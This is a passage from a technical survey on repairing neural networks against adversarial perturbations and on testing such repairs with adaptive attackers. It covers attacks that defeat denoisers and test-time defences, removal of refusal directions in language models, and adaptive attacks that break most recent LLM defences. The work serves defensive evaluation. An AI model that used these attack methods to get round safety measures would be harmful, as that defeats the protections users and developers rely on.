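3. The method finds the highest value of this function by moving each pixel to whichever end of its range raises it. If no wrong class has a positive value, the proof is complete.
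4. Otherwise, the positive values add up to a loss, and gradient descent adjusts the patch to lower it.
5. If the loss is still positive after ten training steps, the method cuts the region in two. The same patch must then pass on both halves. The method repeats the training and cutting for up to 25 rounds.

Cutting helps because DeepPoly replaces the bends in a network with straight lines. Suppose the input to a ReLU ranges from −1 to 3 over some region. DeepPoly bounds the output from above with a line that rises from 0 to 3 over that range, so at an input of 0 the bound is 0.75, while the true output is 0. Such errors build up over the layers. If a cut leaves one half of the region with inputs between −1 and 0, the output there is exactly zero and the error in that half disappears.

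A small example in the paper has two inputs and two classes. The clean input (−0.7, 1) belongs to class 2, and an attacker can change each entry by up to 0.5. The attacked input (−0.2, 1.5) gets class 1. The patch multiplies the input by a 2 × 2 matrix that starts with every entry at 0.1, so at first it adds the same amount to both scores. DeepPoly's bound on the first score minus the second is

0.7x₁ + 0.14x₂ + 1.08

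Its highest value in the region is 1.15, at (−0.2, 1.5), so the proof fails. One training step changes the rows of the matrix to (0.22, −0.8) and (−0.02, 1), and the bound becomes

0.94x₁ − 1.66x₂ + 1.08

At (−0.2, 1.5) the bound is now −1.60, but at another corner, (−0.2, 0.5), it is 0.06, slightly too high. PatchPro therefore splits the region at x₁ = −0.7. The final patch in the paper has the same weights as the patch after the first step, so the tighter bounds on the two halves completed the proof without further training.

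Chi and colleagues used PatchPro to repair three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used between 50 and 1,000 attacked images and radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. PatchPro corrected every attacked image without reducing clean accuracy. The repairs took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes.

They also repaired 35 small networks that each violated a safety rule. The networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. One patch per network, as large as the network itself, fixed every violation tested. It changed none of the advice on 5,000 other test inputs and took 21 seconds on average.

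### Knowing which patch to use

To choose a patch, PatchPro has to identify which region an input belongs to, so it stores the clean originals and checks whether the input lies within r of one of them. But if the system has the stored image and its label, it could return that label without using a patch and give the same guarantee, provided that no two regions with different labels overlap. Overlaps are also a problem for the patches, because PatchPro adds the outputs of all the patches that apply, whereas each proof covers only one patch.

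Much of PatchPro's success seems to come from this recognition. When Chi and colleagues used the same patch for every CIFAR-10 image, it corrected only 8–18% of the attacked images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Using one patch per region corrected 100%.

For an input outside every stored region, PatchPro runs the original network to predict a label, then applies all the patches whose stored images have that label. It then treats the area around the input as a new region and applies the same patches to any input inside it. No proof covers these inputs, and the repair changes their scores, although it did not reduce clean accuracy in these tests.

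PatchPro's results on new images look better than they are because it chose the patches from each clean image before the attack began. The right patches were therefore already in place when the network received the attacked image, but a deployed classifier usually receives only the attacked image. Under AutoAttack, the repaired VGG19 classifier was 93.4% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set and the repaired ResNet18 was 88.3% accurate, exactly matching the two networks' accuracies on clean images.

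Suppose an attacked picture of a dog arrives first and the original network labels it "ostrich". PatchPro then applies the ostrich patches and keeps them for the surrounding region. The clean picture falls in the same region, so it gets the ostrich patches too if it arrives later. When Chi and colleagues ran the repaired VGG19 on attacked images before clean ones, clean accuracy dropped sharply. They suggest adding a detector for attacked images, but the repair would then depend on a component that has no proof.

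### Patching one linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, prove more about what a repair leaves unchanged. Their method, REASSURE, repairs ReLU networks, which divide the input space into linear regions. The same neurons are active for every input in a region, so the network is linear there and a single linear correction can repair the whole region.

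In the paper's example, the output is

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

and must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both neurons are on there, so the output throughout that region is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The method looks for a linear correction p that keeps the output within the limits over the whole region and has the smallest possible maximum size. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

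The correction printed in the paper, −½x₁ − ½x₂, lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. But it lowers the output at the region's corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is below the lower limit. The correction −1.25x₁ + 0.25 keeps the output within the limits at all four corners, and therefore everywhere in the region, and changes it by at most 1.

To confine the correction to its region, REASSURE builds a support function s that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. If M is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input space, the patch is

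max(0, p + Ms − M) − max(0, −p + Ms − M)

Inside the region, s = 1 and the patch equals p. Where s = 0, both terms are zero, so the patch is too. Fu and Li prove that if s falls steeply enough, the output doesn't change in any linear region that doesn't touch the patched one. Neighbouring regions may change slightly, but those that met the specification still meet it. They also prove that the method always finds a patch.

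They used it to correct 100 misclassified MNIST test images, which raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The 100 images are 1% of the test set, so they account for the entire gain. A strictly local repair should behave this way, but it also means the repair hardly helped with other mistakes.

A linear region can be much smaller than the region an attacker can reach, so an attacker can often find another input that the network gets wrong just outside the patch. In Chi and colleagues' tests, REASSURE corrected all the attacked images it was given but very few other attacked versions of the same pictures.

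Their ACAS Xu results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. REASSURE changed the advice on 85% of the test inputs on average, whereas Fu and Li had found almost no side effects on a simpler collision-avoidance network. One possible cause is that the support function didn't fall steeply enough for the theorem to apply.

### Finding the smallest change to one layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur change weights instead of adding a patch. Changing a weight in a ReLU network alters the linear function in each region but also moves the boundaries between regions, which makes an exact repair very hard to compute. Their method, PRDNN, separates the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The activation copy determines which neurons are on and never changes. The value copy uses that pattern to compute the output. If only one layer of the value copy changes, the output changes linearly with that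 layer's weights, so a linear program can find the smallest change that satisfies the specification.

For example, one small network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The specification requires the first output to be between −1 and −0.8 and the second to be between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three of the numbers in the first layer, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

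The smallest total change is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. If no change to the chosen layer can satisfy the specification, the method proves that too.

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a version of SqueezeNet on 752 ordinary photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly. Their method tried to correct all 752 by changing a single layer. It found such a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on normal images by 5.3 points, compared with 13–15 points for fine-tuning.

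PRDNN can also guarantee a network's output along a line or across a flat slice of the input space. It splits the line or slice into pieces on which the network is linear, then enforces the specification at the corners of each piece. One test used 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to the same digit in fog, which required checking 16,024 points. The repair guaranteed the right label at every density of fog along those lines. It also raised accuracy on foggy digits overall from 19.5% to about 62%, but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points.

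This approach doesn't extend to a full robustness region around an image. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so a region around a 784-pixel digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners before the linear regions divide it further.

Even the smallest change in weights can change behaviour a lot. Fu and Li tested an earlier method, MDNN, which looks for the smallest change to the output layer. After it changed the labels of 25 images, test accuracy fell from 96.8% to 6.7%. PRDNN had milder side effects in their tests, but its guarantee does not cover inputs outside the specification. The output of a network repaired by PRDNN can also jump at the boundary between two linear regions, so no finite K exists there and the margin bound cannot apply.

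The table compares the three methods in Chi and colleagues' tests on an MNIST network, with 200 attacked images and a radius of 0.1. The third column uses ten further attacked versions of each image. The fourth gives the share of the 200 originals whose label did not change under a new AutoAttack on the repaired network.

| Method | Given images corrected | Other attacked versions corrected | Originals that withstood a new attack | Clean accuracy lost | Time |
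|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 49.6% | 0% | 6.1 points | 7 minutes |
| REASSURE | 100% | 2.5% | 0% | 0 points | 113 minutes |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1 minute |

PRDNN, REASSURE and PatchPro all met their own specifications. The new attacks defeated PRDNN and REASSURE because the proofs for those two methods covered only the given images or the linear regions around them, while PatchPro's covered everything the attacker could reach from the stored originals.

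*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) also changes weights by solving constraints. It first looks for weights in the last layer or an intermediate one that may be responsible for the errors, then makes small changes to them. Intermediate layers have no labels, so the method infers what their correct activations should look like. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, it raised accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points on attacked images and 45.6 on poisoned data. These measured gains do not guarantee correct behaviour for every input in a region.

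### Proofs about hidden layers

Proofs become harder as networks grow, so both patching methods can start from a hidden layer instead of the input. The proof then covers activations rather than images. When REASSURE patches a linear region of activations, activations in distant regions keep their outputs. But an image that looks nothing like the one under repair can still have an activation inside the patched region, and its output may then change. When Fu and Li repaired AlexNet this way on 50 images, with ten classes, validation accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for PRDNN.

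For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, PatchPro places its patches after the network's second-to-last layer. It attacks each stored image many times, records the activations and finds the smallest box that contains them. If three attacks give the activations (1, 4), (2, 3) and (1.5, 5), the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first entry and from 3 to 5 in the second. DeepPoly then checks the patch over the whole box. Another attacked image might produce (2.1, 4), which lies outside the box, so the check is not a proof about the input region, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge.

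The single-layer patches passed DeepPoly's check on these boxes more often than larger ones with three hidden layers, probably because each extra ReLU adds to the error in the bounds. With the single-layer patches, repairs based on 1,000 images took about an hour and a half on CIFAR-10 and less than 80 minutes on Tiny ImageNet, where the largest networks were ResNet152 and WRN101-2.

A proof over a box of activations could be useful against attacks that write directly to activations. The designer could centre the box on a clean activation and set its width from the threat model. A successful check would then cover every perturbation of the allowed size at that layer for that one input, whereas sampling attacks would test only some of them. None of these papers tried this.

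If the threat model limits the perturbation's length, however, a box includes perturbations the attacker can't make. In 4,096 dimensions, the smallest box containing every perturbation of length ε also contains some that are 64 times as long. The designer may therefore fail to prove that a repair is safe over the box, even though it would withstand every perturbation the attacker is allowed.

### How far the proofs reach

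In these papers, only the MNIST networks have proofs for whole regions around an image, and the largest of these networks has about 315,000 weights. The ACAS Xu networks are smaller, with about 13,000 weights and five inputs. On larger image classifiers, the proofs cover individual images or regions of activations. Repairing many images in these classifiers can also reduce clean accuracy. Chi and colleagues report that APRNN, a successor to PRDNN that keeps the original network's architecture, corrected all 1,000 attacked images on VGG19 but lowered clean accuracy by 82 points.

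None of the four papers repairs a transformer. REASSURE requires a piecewise-linear network, as do PRDNN's guarantees for lines and slices, but attention is not piecewise linear because it multiplies activations by one another. The effect of perturbing one token therefore depends on the other tokens' activations, so a useful K has to be computed over a limited region around those activations.

The margin bound is exact for perturbations after a language model's last normalisation step. There, the model computes each token's score by taking the dot product of the activation h and that token's vector w. If a is the most likely token, its lead over another token b is (w_a − w_b) · h, ignoring any constant term, so K = ‖w_a − w_b‖. The most likely token cannot change if, for every b, the remainder is shorter than the lead divided by K.

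If the model always chooses the most likely token and this condition holds at each step, the whole reply stays the same. A single close decision can make the condition very strict. For example, with scores of 5.0 and 4.9 and K = 4, the remainder must be shorter than 0.025. If the model samples its tokens, the margin bound cannot guarantee an identical reply. For perturbations at earlier layers, where most steering happens, the bound would also have to cover attention in every later layer. Without such a proof, the owner has to rely on testing with attacks.

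## Testing the repaired network against an informed attacker

When there is no proof that a repair works, the evidence for it comes from failed attacks. An attack can fail because the repair works or because the attack is weak, and the measured robust accuracy looks the same either way. The accuracy measured under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

An attack designed without knowledge of the repair is usually weak. The correction module is part of the repaired network, so an attacker who knows its weights can search for a perturbation that still works after the correction. In the two-number example, the score is h₁ + 2h₂, input P has the activation (2, 0), and the module replaces negative values of h₂ with zero. Without the module, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has a length of 0.89 and points along (−1, −2). After the repair, a perturbation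 in that direction must reach a length of 4.47 to change the answer, because the module cancels the change in h₂. An attacker who knows about the module changes only h₁ and succeeds at a length just over 2. The repair therefore raises the required length from 0.89 to just over 2, but a tester who uses only the old direction would overestimate the new length by a factor of more than two.

### The guided denoiser

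The best-known case is a denoiser that Liao and colleagues trained to match a classifier's deep activations. It won the 2017 competition, where the organisers tested each defence against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks from the competing teams. In Liao and colleagues' own tests, the version that matches logits had 75.2% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255.

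Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test at the same perturbation size with an attacker who knew about the denoiser. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could make the classifier give a chosen wrong label every time. The denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so they could run an existing method, projected gradient descent, through the denoiser and the classifier together.

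Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the defence. Carlini had helped to define the oblivious attacker a year earlier, to show that some defences fail even against this attacker. He and Athalye argue that security against such an attacker is not useful, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. The competition result is still valid for the attacks that the teams submitted, but it provides little evidence of robustness to an attack computed through the denoiser.

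### Defences that adapt to each input

Some repairs run a new optimisation for every input, which makes them harder to attack and to test. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The table shows robust accuracy for six of the nine when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, or up to 2 for closed-loop control. The last column gives the time per prediction relative to the original network.

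| Defence | Reported by its developers | Original network alone | Re-test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 0% | 5.6% | 59× |
| SODEF | 57.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 2× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 49.3% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 0% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Denoising after added noise | 69.7% | 0% | 33.7% | 176× |

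The closed-loop control in the table is an earlier version of the self-healing method. Its developers had argued that an informed attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive the controls to zero and the gradients were too difficult to compute. Croce and colleagues answer that a prediction can be wrong even with the controls switched on, and that an approximate gradient is enough. On their copy of the method, attacks made on the uncorrected network left 34.5% accuracy. The same 20-step attack left 9.5% when it took the controls into account, and a stronger search left 5.6%. They had to train their own network and guess some undocumented settings, so their copy may be worse than the original, but the fall from 34.5% to 5.6% came from changing the attack alone. This fall agrees with Chen and colleagues' later test, in which almost all of the benefit on ResNet-18 disappeared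 once the attacker knew the controls.

SODEF, the network with stable equilibria, looked better than it was because of a flaw in the test. Its developers attacked the original network with AutoAttack and passed the resulting images to SODEF. When AutoAttack finds no successful change, it returns the image unaltered, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. SODEF got 60.9% of these right. When Croce and colleagues instead used the most damaging change found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the original network, SODEF got 52.2% right. That was 1.7 points below the original network, a gap that could be partly chance on 1,000 images, but there was no sign of the four-point gain that the developers had reported. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes the same problem in AutoAttack and a related one in four widely used attack libraries, whose gradient attacks return the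 last point of the search even if an earlier point had succeeded.

AID-purifier shows that a repair that improves accuracy against fixed attacks can reduce it against informed ones. It trains a small network to detect from the classifier's activations whether an image has been attacked, then adjusts the image until that network classifies it as clean. Against attacks on the original classifier, this raised accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0%. When the attacker optimised through the purifier, accuracy was 43.8%, lower than with no purifier. The adjustment gives the attacker another way to move an image across a class boundary.

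Five of the nine defences started from a network that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. The pattern is the same for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Before attacking the repair

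The tester first runs every attack on the original network, at the layers, tokens and perturbation sizes in the threat model, and compares the results with published ones. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained image classifier should fall to nearly 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak or the code has a fault, and the tester will later mistake the attack's failure for an effect of the repair.

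Rival defences in the comparison need the same check. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a re-evaluation of a defence called Sabre, found that Sabre's developers had measured 30% accuracy for a standard adversarially trained network that should have scored over 90%, which made the baseline very easy to beat. Fixing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

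An attack that defeats the original network can still fail on the repaired one for technical reasons. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose checking for this by planting failures for the attack to find. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer. For each clean image, they sample some random images well inside the region the attacker can reach and others on its edge, and train the new layer to separate the two groups perfectly, so every image on the edge is a successful attack. If the attack finds none, its failure on the actual defended network is not evidence of robustness.

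The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They also tried about as many random images as the attack uses steps, to see how hard the planted failures were to find. A designer could adapt the test to direct writes by sampling perturbations of the activation instead of images, with the correction module in place.

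If the repair uses a gate, the test needs two versions. In the first, the attacker has to find planted images that the gate misses. An attacker who ignored the gate could still pass this version if the gate rarely fired, so in the second, the attacker has to find planted images that the gate catches. An attack that passes both must be taking the gate into account.

The tester then measures clean behaviour, using the flip rates, divergences and group results already described. For a gate, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting how the detection rate and the false alarm rate change with the threshold. An attacker can always choose a perturbation of zero, so if measured robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy on the same inputs, the attack or the scoring is wrong. For a language model, an attack success rate near zero is suspicious if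 the model also refuses many harmless requests.

### Attacking the whole system

The attacker in the main test should know everything about the repair, including the module's weights and the gate's threshold, and should search with every part of the repair running. To test restoration, the attacker should search for any departure from the reference output, and to test blocking, for the particular output the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues advise trying both kinds of search, because searching for one particular wrong answer sometimes works better than searching for any wrong answer.

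Several comparisons have a known winner, and the wrong winner is a warning sign:

- A search with many steps should do at least as well as a single step. Sabre's developers found the opposite. So did the developers of self-supervised purification, whose 51.0% came from a single-step attack.
- An attacker with access to gradients should do better than one who only receives outputs. If not, the repair is probably hiding the gradients rather than removing the weakness.
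- An attack designed for the repair should do better than one made for the original network.
- Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference. If success keeps rising, the search stopped too early.

The anti-adversaries defence works only by hiding gradients. It changes each input to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This can't correct a wrong label, so any measured gain must come from disrupting the attacker's search. An attack that used only the final labels reduced both the repaired and original networks to 66.6% accuracy.

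*Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (2021) shows how an adaptive test can stop too soon. The method uses a classifier's activations to choose a correction and adds it to the input. On AlexNet, it corrected about 98% of images from a range of fixed attacks. Two attacks designed for the method then succeeded on 31% and 26% of images. Both used only ten steps in the main results, and neither computed the classifier's loss with the correction applied. Success rates this high after ten steps are a reason to look for stronger attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with many steps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

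The test should still include attacks made on the original network, because they can succeed where hidden gradients stop a direct attack on the repaired one. The tester should confirm that these attacks contain perturbations of the intended size. An input should count as robust only if it withstands every attack. If two attacks each succeed on a different 20 of 100 inputs, robust accuracy is 60%, even though each attack alone would give 80%.

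### Increasing the size until the repair fails

The tester next repeats the attack at increasing sizes and plots robust accuracy against size. With no limit on size, every attack should succeed. An attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn any picture plain grey, and one who can set a layer's activations to any vector can replace those from a picture of a dog with those from a picture of an ostrich. If robust accuracy stays high at unlimited size, that is evidence that the test is faulty.

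Accuracy that rises with the perturbation limit is another sign of a fault in the test, because a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. This can happen with language models because a very large perturbation turns the model's reply into nonsense, which a judge won't count as harmful, so attack success seems to fall. The attacker should therefore be free to use perturbations smaller than the limit.

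*Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* tested one network on perturbations with L2 sizes up to 1.6. The method still corrected more than 70% of images at that size, so the the size at which the repair fails is unknown. The tests also can't show where an informed attacker would begin to succeed, because they used fixed attacks.

### New attacks, random noise and repeated runs

The tester should also repeat the attack at untrained layers, in new directions and through the input. If performance drops sharply in any of these tests, the repair is narrower than its main results suggest.

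Testers need to recalculate attack directions on the repaired network, because directions from the original network can make a repair seem to help when it has left the network more vulnerable. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that latent adversarial training made models slightly more resistant to refusal directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable to directions computed from their own activations. The training had concentrated refusal into fewer directions, which made it easier to remove with a single vector.

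Carlini and colleagues suggest testing at least 10,000 random perturbations per input when comparing the search with noise of the same length. If noise causes a failure where the search found none, the search is faulty. But resistance to noise alone is weak evidence that the network will resist an attacker. If one perturbation in a billion causes a failure, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an attacker with gradients may find one quickly.

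The last step is to repeat the work with different random seeds. The tester should train the repair several times and report the spread of results, which shows how much they depend on chance. If the spread is wider than the difference between two repairs, the test hasn't shown which is better. When restarting the attack from different points, the tester should keep the attack's best result for each input instead of averaging over restarts, because an attacker needs only one success.

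If the repair uses random numbers, as the noise-based gate for CLIP does, the attack must work for most draws of those numbers. When Croce and colleagues re-tested the defence that adds noise and then denoises, they averaged the gradient over 200 draws and measured a robust accuracy of 33.7%, instead of the reported 69.7%. Running the attack with the random numbers held fixed is a useful check. If it still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, probably a fault in the attack.

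### Choosing between two repairs

All the numbers in the next table are invented to show how results might look for two repairs of one image classifier. Each score is the percentage of inputs that get the label the original network gives on the clean input, so the unrepaired network scores 100 on clean inputs. The sizes of the changes are relative to the length of the activation.

| Test (invented results) | No repair | Repair A | Repair B |
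|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Fixed attacks, size 0.1 | 3 | 86 | 74 |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| Informed attack, size 0.05 | 21 | 37 | 78 |
| Informed attack, size 0.1 | 0 | 12 | 58 |
| Informed attack, size 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Informed attack, no limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed attack at an untrained layer, size 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 49 |
| Informed attack through the input | 0 | 31 | 60 |
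| Range over five training runs, informed attack, size 0.1 | – | 9–16 | 54–61 |

Repair B withstands an informed attacker better than Repair A. Its score falls from 74 to 58, while Repair A's falls from 86 to 12. The ranges over five runs are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Repair A would look better if only the first three rows were reported. Both repairs fail completely when the size of the adversarial change is unlimited, as they should.

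Suppose attackers target 10% of inputs at size 0.1. If they all use the old fixed attacks, Repair A gives the reference label on

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 86 = 97.7%

of inputs, and Repair B on 94.7%. If they all know the repair, the figures are 90.3% for A and 93.1% for B. B becomes the better choice once about 52% of the attacks are informed. The owner can't count on that share staying low, because one person can work out an attack on Repair A and publish it for everyone else.

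Neither repair is worth using if attacks are rare enough. Against informed attackers, repair B changes fewer labels than no repair only when they target more than 4.9% of inputs. The threshold for repair A is 7.7%, and B already does better than A at that rate, so A is never the best option against these attackers. Both thresholds fall if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as with the gate in the earlier calculation.

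### What to report

Other people can judge a repair only if they can repeat the attack and try a better one. Croce and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the closed-loop result because some settings were missing from both the paper and the code. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier study of published defences in which rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security. They ask developers to release the code and the exact trained model they tested. For a repair to activations, a useful report would contain:

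- the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the layers and tokens the attacker can write to, including whether they come before or after the module
- the size limit, the norm and the activation length used to scale it
- clean results for the original and repaired networks on the same inputs
- each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, with evidence that more steps don't help
- the full curve of accuracy against size, including the point of failure
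- results for each input, for each training seed and for the module or gate switched off

Even a report with all of these can omit an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences don't pass them all. An independent test is more useful than further results from the repair's developers.

Most published evaluations do not include direct attacks on activations. Tests of image defences normally change only pixels, even when the repair acts on hidden layers, as was the case in all nine re-tests by Croce and colleagues. Tests of language models mostly use prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) notes that Meta reported no tests that altered activations or weights in its published accounts of attack testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Studies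 such as Gu and colleagues' do write to activations directly, but only because their threat model starts with an attacker who can do this. For most other repairs, an owner who expects such attacks will have to test against them before relying on the published figures.
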